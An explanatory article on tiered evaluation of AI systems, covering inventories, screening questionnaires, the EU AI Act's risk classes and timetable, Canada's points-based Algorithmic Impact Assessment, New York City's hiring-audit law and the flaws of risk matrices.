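# Tiered evaluation of AI systems: screening, in-depth assessment and continuing validation

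## What tiered evaluation is and where it is required

In tiered evaluation, an organisation gives every artificial intelligence (AI) system a short first check, called screening, then examines the riskier systems in depth and keeps checking the ones it approves. Screening places each system in a risk tier, which determines how thoroughly reviewers will examine it and how tightly the organisation will control it. Banks have long managed their statistical models in a similar way, developers of the most capable AI models screen their own products for dangerous abilities, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 made a version of tiered evaluation law.

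One reason to evaluate AI systems in tiers is that thorough reviews are expensive. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) rate expert judgement as the best form of human evaluation, but too costly and slow to use continuously. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using other software, take even more work to review. An agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt, so reviewers have to run it repeatedly and look at how it behaved along the way.

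Most systems do not warrant a thorough examination. The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that most AI systems pose "limited to no risk", though it gives no count. Its exceptions include software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or decides who can have a loan. An organisation that examined everything thoroughly would spend most of its reviewers' time on tools that summarise meetings or correct spelling, which would delay its review of the loan system. If it examined everything lightly, the loan system would get no more scrutiny than the spelling corrector. Tiering avoids both problems only if the short check reliably identifies the dangerous systems, because any system it lets through gets no thorough examination unless something later prompts one.

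### The sequence of stages

Organisations divide the work differently and have their own names for its parts, but the full sequence has seven stages.

| Stage | What reviewers start from | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Information from staff, purchasing records and suppliers | A list of AI systems with their uses and owners |
| Screening | An entry in the list and answers to a few questions | A finding on whether the system needs deeper review |
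| Tier | The screening answers | A risk tier, with the assessment and controls that go with it |
| In-depth assessment | The system, its documentation and the tier's requirements | Evidence on design, performance, possible harms and safeguards |
| Decision | That evidence | Approval, approval with conditions, or refusal |
| Monitoring | Measurements from the system in use, and limits for them | Regular results, and an alert when the system crosses a limit |
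| Reassessment | An alert, a scheduled date, or a change in the system or its use | A renewed approval, a new tier, a suspension or a retirement |

Many systems skip a stage. An email assistant in the lowest tier may go straight to a brief approval, followed by occasional checks that its use has not changed. US bank regulators accept a similar approach for models of little importance. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank may only need to identify such models, monitor their performance, and watch for conditions that would make them important. A higher-tier system goes through every stage and returns to screening if reassessment finds a new use. Organisations also set escalation triggers, which are conditions chosen in advance, such as a run of customer complaints, that send a system to deeper review.

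Mistakes at one stage affect the stages that follow. A system that nobody lists never reaches screening, and a wrong answer at screening can put a system in a tier where the in-depth assessment is too shallow or never happens. Monitoring can catch some of these errors, but organisations have the least reason to monitor systems they believe to be harmless, including any that screening wrongly classified as low-risk.

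### One model, two uses

Suppose a bank licenses a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. Customer service staff use it to draft emails, while the lending department connects the same model to applicants' financial records and lets it refuse loans.

Both departments use the same model, but only the lending use belongs in a high tier. An employee can fix a bad email draft in a minute, and if nobody catches it, the bank may have to apologize. A bad loan refusal denies a person money, and the same fault may recur across thousands of applications. The applicant may also struggle to contest the refusal because, as the European Commission points out, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision.

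Models, systems and uses are easy to confuse. The *model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A *system* is the model together with whatever makes it usable, such as a user interface (recital 97 of the AI Act, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The *use* is what people do with the system, and for whom. EU law uses a narrower concept, the *intended purpose*, which is the use that the supplier describes in the system's instructions, sales material and technical documents.

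*Model* once meant a representation of something in the outside world, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that today's leading language models are not obviously models of anything. The distinction between models and systems still matters, because legislators give their suppliers different duties.

The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, released in May 2026, would sort the bank's two uses as the example does. According to *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the high-risk category would include any system intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of individuals and exclude those that serve only customer service or marketing. US regulators make a similar distinction using materiality, or how much depends on a model. The Federal Reserve bases materiality on the model's exposure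 (the size of the portfolio it affects, for instance) and its purpose, and notes that a similar model may carry different risks at two banks.

A system's intended use does not always determine how it should be classified. The supplier of a general-purpose system may never have said what it is for. Another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, reads the Act to mean that such a system can count as high-risk if its supplier does not consistently exclude high-risk uses (*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*). Some models can also do things that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. EU law therefore treats general-purpose models separately, by capability, as Tristan Marcelin explains in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note he updated in October 2026.

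Uses also change while the software stays the same. An employee could paste an applicant's bank statements into the email assistant and ask whether to refuse the loan. The bank would then have an unassessed lending system, and its inventory would still list it as an email tool.

Two parties are responsible for all this, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their legal definitions. A *provider* develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If the bank buys a ready-made email assistant, it is the deployer. If it builds the lending system itself around the licensed model, it is also that system's provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. When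 the parties are separate, each has part of the evidence, since the provider knows how it built and tested the system and the deployer knows who the applicants are and how its staff use the output.

### Risk, safeguards and the depth of review

The European Commission's text defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Inherent risk* is the risk before an organisation adds new safeguards, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains afterwards. For the lending system, the inherent risk includes large-scale wrongful refusals. If the bank has an officer review every refusal and also gives applicants a way to appeal, the residual risk is the harm that these safeguards would not prevent.

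A good reason to set the tier by inherent risk is that otherwise the promise of a human reviewer could move the lending system into a low tier, and nobody would carry out the assessment that could show whether the reviewer catches errors. Similarly, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte, human oversight alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the Commission's draft guidelines, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor its area of use.

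Bank supervisors use "inherent risk" more narrowly. The Federal Reserve bases it on a model's complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data, and treats materiality separately. A simple, well-understood formula that governs a huge loan portfolio therefore has low inherent risk but high materiality. In the broader sense, the formula's inherent risk could be high.

The risk of a system is also distinct from the depth of its evaluation, which is how much effort evaluators decide to spend assessing that risk. Risk depends on both the system and its use. Riskier systems usually get deeper evaluations, but a system for social scoring falls in the EU's highest risk class and needs no in-depth assessment because the law bans it. A deeper evaluation also does not make a system safer by itself. If it shows that a safeguard fails, someone still has to repair the safeguard or withdraw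 the system.

El Filali and Bedar make a related distinction between risk assessment and evaluation. Risk assessment sets out in advance what could go wrong and how much of it an organisation will accept. Evaluation tests whether the failures occur, how often and under what conditions. In their view each is of little use alone, because a list of risks that nobody tests only states what might go wrong, and test scores mean little until someone has decided which failures matter.

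*Validation* means checking with evidence that a system works for its intended use, before and after deployment. *Monitoring* is narrower and means regularly measuring a deployed system against limits that the organisation set in advance. EU law has a separate duty called post-market monitoring, which requires providers to collect and review experience from the use of their systems to spot any need for correction. Engineers use "validation data" to mean data for checking and tuning a system during development. A good score on such data does not establish that the lending system works on this bank's applicants. The Federal Reserve warns that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

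### Origins

The practice grew out of banking. In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a bulletin on model validation. The OCC's *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011) replaced it with broader guidance written with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was meant for all the banking organisations it supervised, in proportion to their size, complexity and use of models. It defined a model broadly, as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. This definition covered credit scores and stress tests.

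Canada's federal government applied the idea to public administration in 2019 with a directive on automated decisions, under which departments score a system's likely impact before they use it. The European Commission proposed a law for the whole EU market in 2021, and the final AI Act appeared in July 2024. According to the European Parliament note, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations.

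The AI Act binds companies across the EU. The text that the US agencies issued in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance sets no enforceable standards, although the agencies can still act against unsafe banking practices. The new text also does not cover generative or agentic AI.

### The EU's risk classes and timetable

EU legislators divided AI systems into four risk classes in the AI Act. The first consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. The second, high-risk systems, includes systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit assessment, and systems that are regulated products or safety components of them, such as AI in medical devices. The third consists of systems with transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images as synthetic. The fourth is everything else, which carries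 minimal or no risk and which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

The rules take effect in stages. The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the changes legislators made in 2026.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
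| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses, which include credit assessment according to the National Law Review, by sixteen months from 2 August 2026. For machinery, the Commission must instead write comparable requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

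Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. Member states were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules, and the technical standards setting out how providers can comply were not ready. According to the European Parliament note, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A bank that wants to assess its lending system against the high-risk rules today must therefore interpret much of the law for itself.

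Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lending system that a private bank puts into service in November 2027 and then leaves unchanged is exempt, while a comparable one introduced in January 2028 must comply in full, even though applicants face the same risk from both. Older systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

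## Listing AI systems and asking the first screening questions

Before a bank can apply the high-risk rules to its AI systems, it has to know which ones it has. To build an inventory, staff usually ask each department what it uses, search purchasing records, and ask suppliers which of their products contain AI.

Each entry needs to describe the system as well as name it, because whoever screens the system will work from that entry. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched 11 employees of a large industrial company classify their own AI projects under the EU's AI Act. Employees who had a clear idea of what their system did, for whom and in what setting answered more confidently. Those whose system was unfinished or had many functions often struggled. The researchers recommend asking people to describe a system's inputs, outputs, purpose, users and human oversight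 before they classify it.

### What inventories miss

Much of an organisation's AI arrives inside software it buys for other reasons. AI Forum New Zealand's *Implement AI Risk Assessments* therefore recommends screening at the point of purchase, even when buying from an existing supplier. This misses features added later. For example, a supplier can add CV ranking to recruitment software that a company bought years ago. The company will find out only if its contract obliges the supplier to announce such changes or if someone in recruitment mentions it.

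Staff also use public tools on their own initiative. An employee who pastes job applications into a free chatbot creates no purchasing record and, if company policy forbids this, has good reason not to report it.

Other systems are left off the list because of how an organisation defines AI. Participants in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues often found it hard to tell whether their system met the AI Act's definition. The European Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. These confirm that machine-learning systems count, but they exclude some systems for their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns and adjust their output, without defining limited capacity. A hand-written points formula for ranking job applicants might fall outside the definition and still reject the same people as a trained model would. An organisation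 can avoid this gap by listing any software that makes or shapes decisions about people and applying the legal definition later, although the longer list will take more work to maintain.

Governments have trouble with inventories too. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, after auditing a sample of agencies that included the police and the education department. His office checked again in 2026 and found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress, but nobody has counted the tools independently, so we don't know how many are still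 missing.

Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partly implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations and had yet to set requirements for approving AI tools. The City Council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to analyse the tools that agencies use. By late August, the city had budgeted six positions for the office and announced little else about it. New York's state agencies are in a similar position. An April 2025 audit by the same Comptroller found them largely on their own in regulating AI (Werner, 2025, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*).

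### Screening by questionnaire

Suppose a company has listed a tool that ranks CVs. Several hundred people apply for a job, and a recruiter reads the twenty CVs that the tool ranks highest. The company now has to decide whether the tool needs a thorough review.

One way is to answer a short set of general questions. The Australian Government's *AI screening questions* are seven yes-or-no questions for organisations to answer before, but not instead of, a full risk assessment. The table paraphrases the questions and gives plausible answers for the CV tool and for a restaurant's booking chatbot, assuming the chatbot runs on a large language model.

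| Question | CV-ranking tool | Booking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes | Yes, names and phone numbers |
| Does it deal directly with users, with wide freedom to respond and no meaningful human oversight? | No | Yes |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people find it hard to intervene? | Possibly, since nobody reads the low-ranked CVs | No |
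| Does it make or support decisions about vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented people? | Yes | No |
| Does it operate in a regulated area, or can it have legal effects on individuals? | Yes | No |
| Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest, reverse or redress? | Yes | No |
| Does it serve many purposes, or could people easily adapt it to others? | Yes, if it uses a general-purpose model | Yes |

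If every answer is no, the organisation follows its usual procedures. If any answer is yes, the system may need closer oversight, and the Government recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning.

The CV tool clearly gets the attention it should. But the chatbot also gets three yeses, even though the Government gives a restaurant's booking chatbot as an example of a system that needs less attention than one that decides complaints and refunds. Many ordinary office tools now run on general-purpose language models and handle some confidential information, so a strict reader would refer nearly all of them to the committee, which would then have to do the sorting itself. Organisations can adjust the questions, and one that uses a lot of generative AI would probably need to.

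Australia's federal agencies use a more demanding screen, called a threshold assessment. For each of several kinds of risk, an assessing officer judges the likelihood and consequence, then uses a risk matrix to convert them into a rating. Under the Australian Government's *Inherent risk assessment* guidance, the officer considers only existing, standard controls. If people are unsure or disagree about a rating, they must choose the higher one, and the highest single rating becomes the rating for the whole system. A CV tool with a medium risk of discrimination is therefore a medium-risk system, even if all its other risks are low.

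According to the Australian Government's *Threshold assessment outcome* page, the assessing officer may recommend skipping the full assessment only if every risk is rated low. If even one risk is rated medium, the officer must complete a full assessment, change the system's scope or function until the result is low, or abandon the project. A second official, the approving officer, must review the analysis and agree on whether a full assessment is necessary.

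An agency might, for example, stop ranking applicants and use the tool only to check that they have attached the required certificates. That would remove most of the risk without a long review. But this option could tempt an officer to rewrite the description without changing the system, which is one reason the second official matters.

### Screening by legal list

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, can also be high-risk, but only if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.

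A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm and does only a minor task. Article 6(3) describes four such tasks:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use

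The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate such things as performance at work. Such a system is always high-risk if it has a listed use.

Annex III includes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so it covers the CV tool. Scoring people on their CVs is profiling, so the supplier would almost certainly fail if it argued that the ranking only prepares for the recruiter's decision. A tool that only converted CVs into a common layout could much more plausibly be classed as performing a narrow procedural task.

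Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before they put the system on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 kept both duties but reduced the information that providers must register. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. They can also penalize providers that misclassify a high-risk system, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

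Legislators also used the Omnibus to narrow the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not have a safety function, but any component whose failure would endanger people or property is still a safety component.

The Commission's draft guidelines give examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, but they are not binding. The Commission published them more than three months after the original deadline and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

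### Systems that nobody could classify

A legal list can be hard to apply, even if it looks more precise than a questionnaire. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried out the draft Act on 106 systems from a public library of examples, with 8 to 14 from each of ten business functions. It had worked with partner companies to turn the draft into four questions: whether something is an AI system, whether the Act covers it, whether the Act bans it, and whether it is high-risk.

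appliedAI classed 19 systems (18%) as high-risk and 44 (42%) as low-risk, and thought that one might be prohibited. It could not classify the other 42 (40%). The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Human resources had by far the largest share of high-risk systems, at nine out of ten. In accounting and finance, seven of ten were unclear.

Some of the trouble came from the wording. For example, appliedAI could not tell when recommending work to an employee becomes "task allocation", which is a listed use. It was also unsure whether software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is a safety component, since such software is often not part of the machine.

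The 40% figure probably overstates the difficulty today. appliedAI worked from drafts of the law from 2021 and 2022, before legislators added the exemption for minor tasks. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* also partly attributes the unclear results to thin descriptions of some systems, which is a problem with the inventory more than with the law. The examples were illustrative and came mostly from industry, so the percentages do not describe the whole market.

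*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger follow-up from the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, covered 2,451 AI uses at 628 German startups and used the final Act. Researchers gathered public descriptions of the uses, classified them with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They gave each startup the class of its riskiest use. They could not classify 69 startups, or 11%, often because the class depended on technical details or on how customers would use the product. Of the other 559, 25.4% were high-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties and 48.3% were low-risk.

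The result for German startups does not by itself refute the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, although the institute concludes that the estimate does not hold for them. The Commission's figure is a share of applications, while the institute's is a share of companies. The startups had about four uses each, and a company counted as high-risk if even one of its uses was. If 7% of all uses were high-risk and were scattered at random among companies with four uses each, about a quarter of the companies would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain companies, in which case the same share of companies would imply a higher share of uses.

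### Screening by presumption

The US government starts from a presumption. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21 on their use of AI. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to credit or employment. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An agency that disagrees has to explain in writing why a particular use does not meet the definition. (Waivers are a separate matter, since they excuse an agency from safeguards for a use that does meet it.)

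Whoever wants less scrutiny therefore has to argue for it. A federal agency that interviewed only the applicants its CV tool ranked highest would be using the ranking as a principal basis for employment decisions, so the tool would be high-impact. If its recruiters read every CV and consulted the ranking only afterwards, the agency could argue that the tool was not high-impact. The memorandum does not apply to private employers.

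The phrase "principal basis" is the test's weakness, because an outsider examining the software cannot learn how much weight the office's recruiters give a ranking. New York City has already tried a similar test on private employers.

### Employers who judged for themselves

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city first defined these as tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool met that test if the employer relied on its output alone, gave the output more weight than any other factor, or used it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

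Two employers could therefore use the same CV tool and only one would be covered. Each employer judged for itself whether it was covered and did not have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators posed as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). An employer with no published audit might not have used such a tool, might have decided that its tool was not covered, might not have known about the law, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the results private. The study therefore does not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders have no way to count the employers that did not comply.

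Employers had some reason to decide that the law did not cover them. The maximum fine came to $547,500 a year, while a published audit that showed bias could expose a company to discrimination claims costing far more.

Later work found more audits but left the same gap. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had found 116 bias audits in 44 reports by November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city kept no central collection. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. That comparison is suggestive at best, since much of this software may not rank anyone and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

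In December 2025, the state Comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and its compliance reviews inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

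### Whether owners should classify their own systems

There are good reasons to let the people who build or run a system screen it. They know what it does and who uses it, and they can answer a few questions faster than a central team could learn the basics. A large company may have thousands of tools, most of them harmless. Regulators often let companies decide whether a rule applies to them, so New York's approach was not unusual in that respect.

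People who know a system well may still not know the law. After their 11 observed sessions, Schnitzer and colleagues had 67 more employees classify systems alone with an online tool. Of these, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question of whether EU product law requires a third-party assessment. Answering that question can involve any of 20 separate laws. Employees rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only about 9% opened the expert's contact details.

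The other 46 did not report such difficulty, but the researchers measured confidence and difficulty and did not check whether the classifications were right. In the observed sessions, several people misclassified systems because they answered the questions on banned practices with hypothetical misuse in mind instead of the intended use. A person who makes that mistake may not find the question difficult.

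System owners also have an interest in how the screening questions are answered. appliedAI assumed in 2023 that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. The count of 18 published audits among 391 employers in New York doesn't disprove this assumption, but it gives it little support.

Self-classification is much easier to defend when a decision not to review a system leaves a record that somebody else can check. In Australia's threshold assessment, a second official has to agree with the decision. In the EU, a provider that claims the exemption for minor tasks must write down its reasons and register the system, so the authorities can find it. But a provider that decides its system has no listed use registers nothing, which makes it hard to find, as is a New York employer that decided Local Law 144 did not apply. An organisation can address this internally by recording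 every decision not to review a system in its inventory, with the reasons, and having someone outside the owner's team recheck a sample.

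## Turning the answers into a risk tier

Organisations usually turn screening answers into a risk tier in one of three ways. They add up points, place each risk in a matrix of likelihood against consequence, or apply fixed rules under which one serious feature decides the tier.

| Method | What it does well | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A serious feature counts in full, whatever else is true of the system | Describe the system so that the feature no longer seems to apply |
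| Added points | Several moderate concerns can add up to a high tier | Adjust a few answers, or promise more safeguards, until the total falls below a boundary |
| Matrix | Staff can quickly compare very different kinds of harm | Choose a lower likelihood, or split one risk into several small ones |

### Fixed rules

The EU's AI Act relies mostly on fixed rules, so Schnitzer and colleagues could draw it as a decision tree in which a few yes-or-no answers lead to a risk class. The CV-ranking tool is high-risk because it evaluates job candidates, and a good test result does not move it to a lower class.

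*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this approach as an abstract risk assessment. Legislators and the Commission decided in advance which kinds of system are dangerous and wrote criteria for recognising them. Whoever classifies a system mainly has to establish facts about it, and these are easier to check than an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. The drawback is that the class doesn't depend on scale, so a tool that ranks applicants for one job a year gets the same class as one that ranks a million people.

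People can still disagree about whether a rule applies. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) used a language model to classify 138 uses of AI in phones and wearable devices under the Act. Two of the researchers classified the same uses by hand and agreed with the model on 85%. They took the other 20 or so to a compliance expert.

*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI classifier on written scenarios. The classifier identified 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of those it labelled high-risk were correctly labelled. Limited and minimal risk were much harder to tell apart, and a scenario could be placed in either tier depending on its keywords.

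Suppliers could get a lower risk class by misdescribing their system, because the class depends on the intended purpose stated in their own documents. For example, a supplier could write that its software "organises applications" when it ranks applicants. A rule is harder to evade if it depends on something an inspector can observe, such as whether the software produces a score for each person.

### Canada's points system

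Before Canadian federal departments automate an administrative decision, they must fill in a points-based questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards.

| Area | Examples of what departments answer | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|
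| Project | Reasons for automating, public scrutiny, groups served | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who is accountable | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is hard to explain or keeps learning | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income; whether they are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security, possible bias | 16 | 55 |
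| *Raw impact score* | | *65* | *169* |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted and when | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation measures | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| *Mitigation score* | | *41* | *77* |

The department adds up the points for risk to get the raw impact score, and the points for safeguards to get the mitigation score. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 or more of 77 points, the department reduces the raw impact score by 15%. Otherwise the raw score stands.

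The resulting percentage gives the impact level, which determines the reviews and approvals the project needs. Level I (little to no impact) runs from 0% to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% to 100%.

Adding points lets several moderate concerns count together, but it can dilute a serious one. A system with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points, or 31% of the maximum score. If it scored nothing elsewhere, it would be at Level II. A real system with such effects would almost certainly score points in other areas, but it would need about 34 more to reach Level III. The data questions carry slightly more weight than the impact questions.

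The boundaries matter most when a department qualifies for the deduction. The table compares two projects.

| Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Below 80% | 58% | III |
| 58% | 80% or more | 49.3% | II |
| 60% | 80% or more | 51% | III |

With strong safeguards, the first project drops a level and the second does not, although their scores differ by only three or four points out of 169. A department with a raw score of 58% and 61 mitigation points therefore has a good reason to look for one more safeguard or to interpret an existing one more generously. The deduction can lower the level of any project with a raw score from 51% to almost 59%, and there are similar ranges above the other two boundaries. A project with the maximum raw score stays at Level IV because the deduction only lowers its score to 85%.

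Every system of tiers has boundaries, so some nearly identical projects will always end up in different tiers. Canada's all-or-nothing deduction makes this worse by adding a second boundary. A deduction that grew gradually with the mitigation score would reduce the reward for gaining the 62nd mitigation point.

The online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays the scores, and departments may use it as often as they need, so they can see how their answers affect the result. This helps honest teams learn what makes a project risky, but it also helps others find the easiest way to get a lower impact level.

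The Secretariat's instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when an answer is unknown is harder to defend. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but not for questions about risk, where a team that has not investigated a problem can score better than one that has found it. Australia's threshold assessment instead requires the higher rating in cases of doubt.

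### Whether promised safeguards should count

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) shows that the wording differs between the two. Departments first answer whether they *will* have a process for testing their data for bias, and later whether they *have* one. A project can therefore earn the deduction at the design stage for safeguards that have not yet been built.

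The second round should remove credit for promises the department did not keep, and departments must publish that version. The first result guides which safeguards and consultations the department plans during development. In both rounds, a few questions are about future plans, including whether the team will regularly retrain the model or review its rules.

Even a safeguard that exists may not work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports that a student who had used the Canadian questionnaire complained that many of the mitigation questions were about whether a procedure existed, with no requirements for what it should contain. A department could answer yes because it has an appeals process, even if that process never overturns a decision.

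Departments also get some of the credit for things they have to do anyway. The directive requires projects at every level to consult legal services, monitor outcomes and offer people a way to challenge decisions. The mitigation questions cover all three.

Giving credit for safeguards early encourages teams to plan an audit trail or an appeals process while these are still easy to add, and it recognizes that good safeguards make a system less dangerous. But safeguards that lower the tier may never be tested thoroughly, which is the reason for setting tiers by inherent risk. Canada could base the depth of review on the raw score and let safeguards that have passed a test reduce only the conditions attached to approval.

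### What the published assessments can tell outsiders

Canada does at least publish its results. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada alone had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), its reply to a parliamentary question.

In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system that helps officers manage a workload of benefit claims got 30 risk points and 29 mitigation points, which put it at Level I. The team that oversees the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), and the scale has changed. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum of 126 risk points, so 30 points would have been 24%, just inside Level I, compared with 18% on today's scale. Anyone comparing published scores from different years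 needs to check which version the department used.

Readers also can't tell from a published score whether another team would have reached the same one, because many of the answers are judgements. For instance, departments rate a decision's possible effect on people's rights as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", and then explain their choice.

Johnson and Heidari's small study comes closest to testing how people use the questionnaire. In March 2023 they divided 38 university students into teams of three or four. Each team evaluated an imaginary video chatbot using the Canadian assessment, one from Microsoft or one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council. Half the teams had a chatbot for job interviews, and the other half had one that users could adapt to any purpose.

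Many students who used the Canadian version did not understand how it produced its scores or what the scores meant. One wanted to return after a first draft to see which other answers would have lowered the score. The Canadian questions assume a specific decision, so students with the general-purpose chatbot found them a particularly poor fit. Across all three assessments, 19 students changed how concerned they were about generative AI, and 15 of them became more concerned. So the questionnaires may be useful for making people think, even if the scores are unreliable. The researchers did not check any score against a correct answer, and the students knew far less about their systems than a real team would.

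### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one axis and categories of consequence on the other. Each cell has a rating, often shown as green, yellow or red. Users normally treat risk as likelihood multiplied by consequence, so they assume a higher rating means a larger expected loss.

In 2008 the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that this is often false. Suppose a bank considers losses of up to $1 million and divides its matrix at a likelihood of 50% and a loss of $500,000. It rates a risk "high" if both values are in the upper half, "low" if both are in the lower half, and "medium" otherwise.

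| Possible fault | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant quotes wrong fees | 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | Medium |
| Lending system misjudges incomes | 45% | $450,000 | $202,500 | Low |

The lending fault has more than twice the expected loss but gets the lower rating. If the bank gave full reviews only to medium and high risks, it would review the email assistant but not the lending system.

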